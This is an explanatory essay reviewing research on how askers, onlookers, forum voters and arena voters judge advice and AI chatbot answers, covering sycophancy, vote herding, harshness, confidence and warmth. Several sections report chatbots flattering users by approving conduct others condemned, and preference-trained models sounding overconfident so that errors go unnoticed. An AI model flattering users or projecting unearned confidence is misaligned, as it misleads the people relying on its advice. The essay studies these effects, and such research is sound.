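The paper's chi-square statistic of 103.35 implies that the other two chatbots got 125 and 102 votes, but it doesn't show which chatbot got which total. If these choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the sycophantic chatbot would win 69% of two-way votes against one of them and 73% against the other. The difference between 125 and 102 votes is small enough to be due to chance. So these askers clearly rewarded agreement, but there is no clear sign that they disliked challenge more than neutrality.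 At least a fifth of them chose the chatbot that argued with them.

People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those who chose either rival to say that their choice understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. The groups were about equally likely to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In another of the studies, 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, and the sycophantic one scored higher for emotional support but not detectably higher for practical advice or new perspectives. A developer who treats an asker's vote as a judgement of the advice may instead be measuring how understood the asker felt.

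### Are onlookers readier to recommend drastic action?

Onlookers may recommend drastic action more readily than askers would choose it, since an onlooker who votes for "leave him" does not have to find a new flat. The most closely related experiments do not establish that this happens.

*Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) pooled 49 studies in which 7,576 people made risky choices for themselves and for others. It found no overall difference, with an average gap of 0.009 standard deviations. But the results varied by topic. People took less risk for others than for themselves in medical decisions, by 0.27 standard deviations, and more in relationship decisions, by 0.55.

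The relationship result does not directly test the claim, because the scenarios were about starting a relationship or moving one forward. Someone who would choose for a friend to ask a colleague out might not choose for her to leave her husband. All the relationship studies used or adapted the same set of hypothetical scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Batteux and colleagues also excluded studies of advice. Participants in the studies they included made the decision for the other person, who had no say, while a voter only endorses a suggestion that the asker can ignore.

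A risky choice also differs from a severe one. For the woman in the invented letter, whose boyfriend twice took money from their savings, leaving means giving up a four-year relationship for an uncertain future, while staying means risking the savings again, so a voter with a taste for risk could choose either. If the onlooker sees the problem mainly as a choice between losses, the pooled results suggest a preference for less risk, because people took less risk for others when losses were at stake. None of the relationship scenarios involved a loss, so nobody knows whether that caution extends to break-ups.

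Experiments outside relationships don't support the claim any better. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* found that cautious participants took more risk for strangers than for themselves, while those who liked risk took less. Neither shift appeared when they chose for friends. If advice works the same way, onlookers would be less extreme than askers. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that people who had learned the odds by experience were more cautious with another person's possible winnings than with their own. The difference disappeared when people were given a written description, which is usually all an onlooker has.

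Having nothing to lose could also make voters careless, though not necessarily severe. Batteux and colleagues describe an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk with someone else's money than with their own. The difference disappeared once the experimenters held them accountable. An anonymous voter is not accountable to the asker, which gives some reason to expect careless votes.

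Distance can also improve judgement. *The role of anticipated regret in choosing for others* cites evidence that people reason more wisely about a problem when it is presented as somebody else's. So if onlookers did vote for "leave" more often than askers, the vote alone wouldn't show whether they were being reckless with another person's life or seeing more clearly what the asker would rather not see.

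The results for askers also need caution, because they show only that askers dislike one kind of severe verdict, "you were wrong". "Leave him" is also severe, but it faults the boyfriend. An asker who already wants to leave may hear it as support, and a sycophantic chatbot might give that advice. Ibrahim and colleagues' topics included people thinking of ending a friendship, and agreeing with them would mean backing the drastic option. Askers may therefore like some severe verdicts more than onlookers do, and others less.

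A direct test would use letters from people who are really deciding whether to leave, and pair a tactful answer advising them to leave with a tactful answer advising them to stay. The askers would vote on the answers to their own letters, and onlookers would vote on the same pairs. With about 390 voters in each group, spread over many letters, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 50% of one group and 60% of the other preferred "leave". It should also record which way each asker was leaning before reading the answers.

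### How a forum vote differs from a blind pair

Forum voters are mostly onlookers too, but they vote under different conditions. In a blind test, a voter sees two answers side by side and doesn't know what anyone else chose. On Reddit, a member sees a comment and its score, and often votes it up or down without reading the alternatives. Members can also up-vote several comments or none, so an up-vote doesn't necessarily mean the voter preferred one answer to another.

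Votes also determine what later members read. When Glenski and Weninger (2016) studied Reddit for *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, the site by default ranked replies to the same post or comment by their ratio of up-votes to down-votes. It displayed only the top 200 comments, while popular posts could attract thousands, so a comment that fell in the ranking early might have almost no readers who could vote it back up.

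Few readers vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors do. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a small and unusually active group decides what everyone else sees.

A high score could mean that a comment is good or that early votes attracted more votes. To separate these explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor assigned the first vote at random in *Social influence bias* (2013). According to MIT News, they manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news-sharing site over five months. Some comments got an artificial up-vote and some a down-vote, and the researchers compared both with comments they had left alone. Random assignment should have made the groups equally good on average.

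An artificial up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote the comment. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have up-voted it, 66 would now do so. The comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average, and their chance of a very high rating rose by 30%. A down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also prompted other members to correct it with up-votes, and the two effects cancelled out. Herding appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not of economics, IT, general news or "fun", and none of these categories is personal advice.

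According to Glenski and Weninger, the site ranked comments by recency, so an up-vote did not move a comment up the page. The visible score must have influenced voters in some other way. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the artificial votes drew more people into voting and also changed how the same kinds of people voted. At least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

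Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit, where votes do affect position. Between September 2013 and January 2014 they gave random votes to posts and comments and checked the scores four days later. An up-vote raised posts' final scores by 11% on average but did not significantly raise the average for comments. A down-vote cut comments' scores by 37% and nearly halved their chance of reaching 2,000 points.

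The two experiments had different results for comments. On the first site an early up-vote helped and an early down-vote did no lasting harm, while on Reddit the down-vote was harmful. The ranking rules may explain the difference. Glenski and Weninger suspect that in a long Reddit thread one down-vote can push a comment below the 200 that are visible, so nobody sees it and corrects the vote. They did not record the comments' positions, so they could not check this.

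Herding amplifies whatever the first voters happened to like, and a harsh comment that annoys one of them may disappear. Neither experiment gives reason to think herding favours harshness.

### Why a top-voted harsh comment may lose a blind comparison

Suppose two people on a forum answer the letter about the savings. The first writes "Leave him, he's a thief" within a minute. The second spends half an hour writing a tactful answer with the same verdict. By then the first reply is at the top of the page. All 1,000 people who open the thread read the blunt reply, and 10% upvote it, giving it 100 votes. Only 200 scroll down to the tactful one, so it gets 40 votes even though 20% of its readers upvote it.

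The tactful answer pleased twice as large a share of its readers as the blunt one did, but it still has less than half the votes. In a blind pair, everyone would read both answers, and the tactful one would probably win. Ranking by ratio instead of by total would help it climb, but only once enough people had found it. Visible scores would make the blunt reply's lead look like a recommendation. Glenski and Weninger mention a more drastic experiment in which Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking in an online music market, and the false popularity became real over time.

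Luck matters more at the top of a long thread. If hundreds of comments compete and timing affects their scores, the winner was probably both well liked and posted at a good time. A blind comparison removes the effect of timing, so the winner, whether harsh or gentle, should do less well there than its score suggests.

Forum members may also be voting on the verdict rather than the quality of the advice. Votes on r/AmITheAsshole decide whether the asker was in the wrong, so an up-vote for a rude comment may only mean that the voter agrees she was. That reason for choosing the rude comment disappears in a blind pair where both comments give the same verdict. Members also chose to join a forum that judges people, and they learn from the top comments what sort of reply does well there. A paid panel or Arena's users may not share those tastes. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's verdicts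 may reflect the norms of a particular population, although their findings about AI models held up when they used verdicts from paid online workers instead.

Still, a blunt comment at the top of a forum probably did please many of its members. Most of the comments Glenski and Weninger followed never received a vote, while a few scored in the thousands, and a 25% boost from one early vote is far too small to explain that range. But Isley and colleagues' side-by-side test suggests that a blunt comment often would not please other readers more than a tactful version.

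The same caution would apply to a show of hands, but a web search found no documented audience vote in which a harsh AI answer beat a gentler one.

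## Why severity and strong feeling can win votes

Even if most readers prefer tact, a harsh answer could win votes when voters take its severity as a sign of quality. A severe verdict may make the adviser look clever. Condemning a wrongdoer may make the adviser look trustworthy, and words that express moral emotion may hold readers' attention. A blunt answer may also seem honest simply because most chatbots are so agreeable. The evidence for the first three ideas comes from book reviews, money games and tweets, so applying it to votes on AI advice is an extrapolation.

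### Severe critics can look clever

In 1983 the psychologist Teresa Amabile published "Brilliant but Cruel", an experimental paper on how people see negative reviewers. She took excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same critic, removed the critic's name, and made a positive and a negative version of each. She then asked 55 students to judge the reviewer's intelligence. They thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot", as she told the journalist Clive Thompson in an account excerpted by The Dish (2014). They also found the negative reviewer crueller and less warm.

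The paper's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, adds that negative reviewers seemed more intelligent even when independent judges thought the positive review was better and more forceful. This is the strongest evidence for the explanation, but the students were judging the critic, and a person can think a critic clever while finding someone else's review more useful. In a preference vote, seeming intelligent helps an answer only if voters let that impression influence their choice.

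Harsh critics can look clever without judging well. In a chapter of *Creativity at Work* (Reiter-Palmon, Fisher and Mueller, 2020), Justin Berg describes his study of circus professionals who predicted how audiences would like new acts. Managers judged the acts more harshly than performers who created their own acts, and they predicted the audience's response less accurately. The two groups' jobs differed in other ways, so harshness may not have caused the managers' errors, but it wasn't a sign of expertise.

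More recent experiments point the other way from Amabile's. In a working paper, *Are Critics More Credible*, Kim and Goodman (2023) had people read positive or negative reviews of products such as blenders, wine and hiking trails, and the readers found the negative reviewers less credible. Across nine of the studies, including one with no significant result, the pooled gap was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.54). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random positive reviewer would seem more credible than a random negative one about 61% of the time. A "Verified Park Ranger" badge made reviewers of a hiking trail more credible overall but did not reduce the gap between positive and negative reviewers.

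Kim and Goodman attribute the penalty to surprise. Most online reviews are positive, so a negative one breaks the norm, and readers hold this against its writer. To test this, they compared products that people expect to be well reviewed with services expected to be badly reviewed.

| What the review was about | Credibility of negative reviewer | Credibility of positive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries and chocolates (praise expected) | 3.94 | 4.61 |
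| Car parks and driver's licence offices (complaints expected) | 4.21 | 4.24 |

When readers expected complaints, the penalty disappeared, but negative reviewers still gained no advantage. The same thing happened with a vacuum cleaner from an unknown new brand.

These experiments do not directly contradict Amabile's. Their credibility scale combined expertise with trustworthiness and, in some studies, lack of bias, so a critic could score badly on it and still seem intelligent. Readers may also expect a professional book critic to find fault. If expectations matter in the same way for advice, a severe verdict should hurt an adviser's credibility only slightly on a forum such as r/AmITheAsshole, where members expect one, and more in a chat window, where users expect encouragement.

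### Condemning a wrongdoer can look trustworthy

"He stole from you and lied about it" passes judgement on someone other than the reader. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that people may gain a good reputation by punishing wrongdoing that did not harm them. They propose that trustworthy people lose less, on balance, by punishing selfishness, because they benefit more from deterring harm to others (the victim may return the favour, for example) and have more allies to protect them from retaliation. Others can therefore treat punishment as evidence of good character.

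The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let q be the share of people who are trustworthy, G the gain from trusting one of them, and L the loss from trusting someone who isn't. Suppose people punish only when it is cheap for them, which happens with probability t for trustworthy people and x for the rest. Trusting a punisher then pays if

q × t × G > (1 − q) × x × L

or, rearranged,

t/x > (1 − q) × L / (q × G)

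If the right-hand side is 2, trusting a random stranger leaves you worse off on average, but trusting a punisher leaves you better off as long as trustworthy people are more than twice as likely as others to lose little by punishing.

Jordan and colleagues tested the idea with a two-stage game for real money. In the first stage, one player saw another refuse to share money with a third person, and could pay to punish the refusal. In the second stage, a new player, who knew whether the first player had punished, chose how much money to entrust to the first player. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the first player decided how much to give back.

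Punishers received 16 percentage points more of the new player's money than non-punishers did. They deserved some of this trust, because they also returned 8 points more. Fear of the punishers probably doesn't explain the extra money, because their advantage shrank to 3 points in a second experiment, which replaced the trust stage with one in which it paid to be generous to people who retaliate.

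In another version of the game, the first player could also share money with someone in need. The effect was much smaller when people had this better way to show their character.

| What the first player could do | Extra trust in punishers | Extra trust in helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Punish only | 16 points | – |
| Help only | – | 39 points |
| Punish and help | 4 points | 37 points |

When people could help as well as punish, punishers were no more trustworthy than non-punishers, and fewer people chose to punish (30%, down from 41%). Punishing but passing up a chance to help reflects badly on a person.

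This suggests that, in the case of the letter about the savings, condemning the boyfriend should help an answer most when its rival neither condemns him nor helps the asker. If both answers give her useful help, the condemnation should add little. A tactful answer with a firm verdict may then do at least as well as a hostile one, because it condemns the act and shows concern for her. This is only an analogy, since helping in the game meant giving away money, and kind words don't require giving anything up.

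The main objection to this explanation is that a chatbot risks nothing by calling the boyfriend a thief, and neither does an anonymous forum member. Under the model, condemnation that carries no risk should persuade nobody. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people punish out of moral outrage and may carry the habit into anonymous settings where they gain nothing from it. Voters might similarly reward condemnation out of habit, but the experiment did not test this.

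An asker is also likely to see condemnation as a defence of the victim only when it is aimed at someone else, while an onlooker may see it that way even when it is aimed at the asker.

### Moral and emotional words may spread

The best-known evidence that strong feeling attracts an audience comes from Twitter. In 2017 William Brady and colleagues analysed more than half a million tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that expressed both moral judgement and emotion was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called "moral contagion". If the increases compound, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than one with none (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73).

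Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn challenged the finding in 2021. Brady's team had not assigned the words at random, so people who used them might have differed in other ways, as might the events they were tweeting about. To show how easily such data can mislead, Burton's team built a deliberately absurd model that predicted retweets from the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared, and the moral contagion model performed no better. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a replication and a pooled analysis of many datasets, which found a smaller but still positive association between the words and sharing on average. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke of one dataset, but the association could still have a cause other than the words themselves.

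Sharing a message is also different from judging its quality. People retweet to show which side they are on or to mock an opponent, and may not think the message is well argued. Retweets are public, while a voter comparing two chatbot answers usually has nobody to impress.

Strong feeling has not always helped when researchers have asked readers to judge quality. Orlova, Friedlander and colleagues (2025), in a paper on students' ratings of their professors, cite a 2016 study of consumer reviews by Folse and colleagues. When a negative review was full of exclamation marks and extreme language and its writer seemed to be a novice, readers thought worse of the writer and found the review less helpful. "Leave him NOW!!!" might therefore spread further than a calm answer but still get fewer votes in a blind comparison.

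### Bluntness may stand out among agreeable chatbots

The fourth explanation is a conjecture that has not been directly tested. If chatbots approve of nearly everything, the asker learns little from their approval and may take criticism more seriously because it is rare.

A rough calculation shows why preferring criticism could be rational. The chatbots that Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested approved of 51% of the conduct that Reddit users had condemned. Suppose a chatbot also approves of 90% of acceptable conduct (a figure invented for this example). Suppose too that the asker thinks she is equally likely to be right or wrong. Approval then raises her chance of being right from 50% to 64% (0.90/1.41), while criticism raises her chance of being wrong from 50% to 83% (0.49/0.59). Criticism is much more informative, so a voter who wants the truth might value it more.

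This argument favours a severe verdict but gives no reason to prefer a hostile manner. "You were wrong" is just as informative with a kind sentence in front of it. The calculation also assumes that the asker wants to learn the truth, but askers in the same team's experiments trusted a critical adviser's integrity less than an approving one's.

Another problem for the contrast explanation is that it requires surprise to help a blunt answer, but the work on product reviews found that unexpected negativity damages a reviewer's credibility. Both could be true if readers see praise as normal in a product review but empty from a chatbot. A researcher could test this by showing some voters a series of flattering chatbot answers and others a series of balanced ones, then asking both groups to vote on the same pair of answers. If contrast matters, the blunt answer should do better with the first group.

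### Voters prefer answers that sound less human

Two analyses from 2025 looked for patterns in real judgements of AI answers. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured how human each answer sounded. The researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable the text would be after "He said" or "She said", and how probable it would be after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so a positive score means the text sounds more like a person. They measured warmth the same way, by comparing speakers such as a friend or mentor with speakers such as a stranger or dictator, and status by comparing verbs such as "commanded" with verbs such as "pleaded".

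Across five collections with more than 400,000 examples, the preferred answers sounded less human, less warm, more distant and higher in status than the rejected ones. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, the preference for less human-like answers held in every topic the researchers identified, including life advice. In another collection, greetings were an exception.

This is weak evidence that voters like a cold, commanding manner, because the differences are small. In PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from people in many countries, preferred answers sounded about 4% less human, and this was the largest gap of the five. Many of the losing answers were also worse. In one example, a user asked how to change some computer code, and the losing model replied only that it would be happy to help, while the winner explained how to do it. The method scores only the first 300 characters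 of an answer, so an opening pleasantry strongly affects the score.

In a more direct test, the researchers then trained a model to sound less human and asked paid readers to compare its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. A majority of readers chose the less human answer for 40% of the questions and the original for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some readers liked the original for being friendly. Others disliked an AI that claimed to be sorry or pretended to care. This is the closest evidence here that warmth from a chatbot can seem dishonest, but those readers objected to false feeling and did not ask for severity.

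### Good reasons win, and rudeness divides voters

In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues studied PRISM in more detail, using 7,960 English conversations. In each one, a person rated two to four answers to their own opening message on a 100-point scale. Google's Perspective software estimated the probability that each answer showed qualities such as compassion or toxicity. Perspective defines toxicity as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The researchers then estimated how each quality related to an answer's score and to its chance of scoring highest, holding the other qualities constant.

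The table shows the change associated with a 10-point rise in each probability. Its figures are compounded from the published coefficients, so they differ somewhat from the paper's percentages, which are one-tenth of the effect of a rise from 0 to 100.

| Quality of the answer | Odds of the highest score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +10.9% | +12.9% |
| Compassion | no clear effect | +1.8% |
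| Respect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Personal story | −4.3% | −6.3% |
| Toxicity | +7.6% | −6.4% |

Reasoning and nuance had the largest effect on both measures. Compassion raised the score a little but did not clearly help an answer win. Personal stories hurt, although they can succeed in forum comments. Voters may have rejected them as false because a chatbot has no personal experiences, so the result is little evidence of how such stories would do when a human tells them.

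Toxicity raised an answer's odds of coming first but lowered its score. This can happen when an answer divides its readers. Suppose a rude answer gets 80 points from six people and 10 from the other four, while a polite answer gets 60 from all ten. The rude answer wins six votes to four, but its average score is 52. Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the scores, which gives very low ratings extra weight, so a few angry readers could account for much of the drop.

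The link between toxicity and winning was clear only in conversations on topics users considered controversial. In those conversations, a 10-point rise in toxicity went with 9.6% higher odds of the top score, and more respectful answers scored slightly lower. Users who wrote toxic messages rated toxic answers higher than other users did, and people under 45 rated them lower than older people did.

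Answers rated as toxic may win votes because users dislike evasion, rather than because they enjoy rudeness. An answer that engages with a controversial question has to use some of its heated vocabulary, which the software may count as toxic, while an answer that declines to comment can stay polite. The analysis does not separate these two explanations. It also relies on some of the same data as *HumT DumT*, so the two studies are not fully independent, and both cover models that are now several generations old.

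### When a harsh answer should win

None of the four explanations supports a general preference for harsh answers. Only a narrow form of the idea that severe answers seem more intelligent remains plausible. It predicts that a severe verdict will win when the voters are onlookers who expect criticism and the two answers are otherwise about equally good. The preference for higher-status language in AI answers fits this idea, but it could equally be due to the stronger models' better content. Reasoning had a much clearer effect, so if "leave him" comes with two specific reasons, "talk to him" comes with none, and "leave him" wins, the reasons are the more likely cause.

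The trust explanation has not been tested on AI answers. It predicts that a condemning answer will beat an evasive one when the letter describes a clear wrongdoer. A hostile tone should add little if the other answer gives the same verdict and useful help. This fits Isley and colleagues' finding that readers preferred tactful versions of the same verdict.

Strong feeling is most likely to win votes when the topic is controversial and voters already share the anger. A hostile answer could then win a narrow majority of votes and still have the lower average rating. The retweet studies add little to this prediction, because they measured sharing and the AI data measured ratings. The same words should help less, and may lose votes, among calmer voters or on an ordinary question about money or chores.

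If contrast explains the votes, a blunt verdict should do best with people who have used agreeable chatbots for a long time and stopped believing them. The advantage of bluntness should also fade as more chatbots become blunt, which the other three explanations don't predict.

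## Confidence and correctness

Both of the invented answers that tell the woman to leave her boyfriend add that "he'll do it again." Nobody can know that, but the phrase makes the adviser sound sure, and a voter who can't check the prediction may take this confidence as a sign of knowledge.

An answer can express confidence through its wording or through a number such as "80% likely". It is correct if it is true. An adviser is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. Judging calibration takes more than one answer, and calibration alone doesn't make an adviser useful. Someone who guesses at every yes-or-no question and claims to be 50% sure is well calibrated but unhelpful.

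Advice such as "leave him" is hard to judge as true or false, so most of the evidence on confidence comes from forecasts, factual questions and computer code.

### How the less accurate adviser can win

In an invented example, two advisers answer the same 100 factual questions. Adviser A always sounds certain. Adviser B is calibrated, and claims to be 95% sure on 40 questions and 60% sure on the other 60. For each question, one voter compares the two answers but can't tell which are right. When both advisers sound sure, the voters split evenly. When B hedges, 65% choose A.

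| | Questions | A is right | B is right | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is 95% sure | 40 | 32 | 38 | 20 |
| B is 60% sure | 60 | 33 | 36 | 39 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 74 | 59 |

A wins 59% of the votes, which would be a 63-point lead on Arena's scale, with nine fewer right answers than B. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, puts them in the opposite order. It is the average of

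(p − o)²

where p is the probability the adviser gave and o is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.16.

A few voters who check the answers would not change the result. If the advisers' errors are independent, and these voters always pick the right answer when only one is right and pick at random otherwise, A gets about 45.5% of their votes. Two-thirds of all voters would therefore have to check before A lost its lead.

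### The confidence heuristic

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) tested whether people favour an adviser who sounds sure. College students judged two fictional financial advisers, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

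The students also tended to think that the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct calls. Price and Stone call this tendency a confidence heuristic, or rule of thumb. Mental laziness probably doesn't explain it, because people who enjoy hard thinking seemed, if anything, more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

In a 2001 press release, apparently about an early version of this work, Wake Forest University said that both advisers made the same number of correct predictions about 24 fictional stocks, yet two-thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

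A call presumably counted as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. If a stock rose, "95% likely to rise" and "65% likely to rise" would both be correct. So the students chose an adviser who was worse calibrated, but not one who was right less often. The invented table also gives the confident adviser fewer right answers, a case these experiments did not test.

### "I am not sure" and "a 57 percent chance"

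Later experiments suggest that people mind an unsure adviser more than they mind uncertain advice. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice and forecast uncertain events, some of them sports games. The advice was always good. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of how it was worded.

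| Wording of the advice | How people judged it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think" the Cubs will win | Worse than a flat "the Cubs will win" |
| A "57 percent chance" that the Cubs will win | As good as a flat prediction, or better |
| The Cubs are "more likely" to win | As good as a flat prediction, or better |
| The teams will score between 197 and 217 points | As good as a single number, or better |
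| A confident adviser adds "probably" | Worse |

Two of the studies asked people to choose between advisers, which is close to a preference vote, and most chose the one who gave uncertain advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) also tested whether people would use an adviser's forecast instead of their own. In all but one of those studies, people leaned towards the adviser's forecast more often when it included a range, although the difference was not always statistically significant.

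These results and the confidence heuristic can both be true if people look for signs that an adviser knows the subject. "I am not sure" suggests that the adviser doesn't. "A 57 percent chance" suggests that someone has calculated the odds, while a flat "the Cubs will win" claims more than anyone can know about a baseball game. Price and Stone's advisers both gave probabilities, so both seemed to have calculated the odds, and the bolder numbers looked like greater knowledge. To test this explanation, a researcher would have to compare a flat prediction, a bold probability and a moderate one in the same experiment.

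Small changes in wording can matter too. *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024) gives its finding in its title.

Adviser B could therefore win more votes without changing its answers. If B said "there's a 60% chance" instead of "I'm not sure", A's share on those 60 questions might fall from 65% to, say, 45%. B would then win the contest by 53 votes to 47. Similarly, "he's more likely than not to do it again, so leave" might do better than "I'm not sure, but I'd leave."

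Nobody in these studies asked for personal advice, though, and sports fans know that games are unpredictable. When a question has a definite answer that the adviser ought to know, such as the capital of Australia, saying "57 percent" may just make the adviser sound ignorant.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Early research on AI answers found a similar problem. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), paid online workers judged summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by AI models of the time. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each text for ten kinds of error. The researchers estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much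 less.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They also checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The workers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

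Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound surer, so this doesn't show that sounding sure raises the score. The check on factual errors is stronger evidence, but the researchers acted as their own experts and knew what they were testing. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so they had to leave many answers out of the comparison.

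The workers also struggled to judge facts separately from an answer's other qualities. The researchers sometimes slipped in an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual errors, as if being off topic made it false. A bad first impression seems to have affected their judgment of the whole answer, and a good impression created by a confident tone may do the same.

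Training on such judgements could make models sound more confident. At the same quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had trained heavily on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the two models differed in other ways. They also cite a 2023 study in which Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time. All these models are now several generations old.

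### Confidence labels and right answers

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which compared the effect of confidence with the effect of being right. In June 2025, 5,151 American chatbot users each saw one screenshot of a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine and a chatbot's answer, which was either right or wrong.

One question was about the acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons on a frictionless surface. The right answer was 2 metres per second squared, found by dividing force by mass, and the wrong one was 8, found by multiplying them. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase like "plant experts agree".

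Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right. Among those who saw a sign of confidence, high confidence earned an average of 3.77 and low confidence 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The randomly assigned confidence label therefore affected the ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

Both effects are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a right answer would be higher than a random rating of a wrong one only about 55% of the time. The two effects did not detectably depend on each other, so a wrong answer marked "high confidence" should have looked about as accurate as a right answer marked "low confidence". If people voted according to these ratings, each of those two answers would win about half the time.

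The participants then found out whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, their trust in the chatbot rose by an average of 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell most when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. So people punish confident errors, but only once they know about them, and Arena's voters usually don't find out whether an answer was right.

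People also disagree about what a chatbot's confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its work, a belief that gives a user little reason to check it again.

In a separate survey of 1,000 American users, only 14 said they always verified a chatbot's answers. For relationship and family advice, 58% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 79% for health. In the experiment, participants were more suspicious of medical answers than of the others.

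Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot rather than voting between answers, and had nothing to gain by doing the calculation. A voter who saw "2" and "8" side by side would know that at least one was wrong, and might do the division.

### Warmth and the decision to check

A friendly tone can also make readers less wary of an answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and half of its suggestions were wrong. For example, it sometimes suggested that Asian elephants were the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

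Some participants used a neutral chatbot, while others used a warm one that gave the same answers but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep talking. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and wording, so their results may not apply to models trained to be warm.

Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Personal habit mattered much more, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to check.

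When the chatbot was wrong, people with the warm version were more likely to give its answer as their own. The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds (p = 0.030), or roughly double the odds. In the fitted model, this raises a typical participant's chance of repeating the error from about 35% to about 53%.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large, at 0.66 (p = 0.057). The difference between the two could easily be chance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong. Published sources disagree on the answer to one of the questions, which asked what year a country first recognised internet access as a human right.

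A reader can agree with one answer but prefer another. The preferred answers in Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's data were slightly less warm, so a warm answer could leave more people believing an error and still lose the vote.

### Votes on answers that people can test

People may judge correctness better when they can try an answer out. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collects votes on code and lets voters run both programs before choosing. To check the votes, two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, judged 470 of the comparisons again. They ran all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison.

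| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First expert and original voters | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Second expert and original voters | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two experts | 83.2% | 0.67 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The voters agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the experts were also giving preferences, so if both groups liked an attractive program with a hidden fault, that would count as agreement in the table.

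*WebCraftBench* (2026) compares votes on web applications with the results of software tests. The application with the better test score also won the vote in 168 of 197 pairs, or 85.3%. Excluding pairs with nearly equal scores raised agreement above 90%. These figures probably overstate how often ordinary votes would agree with the tests, because six reviewers had first checked every vote and corrected those they thought careless.

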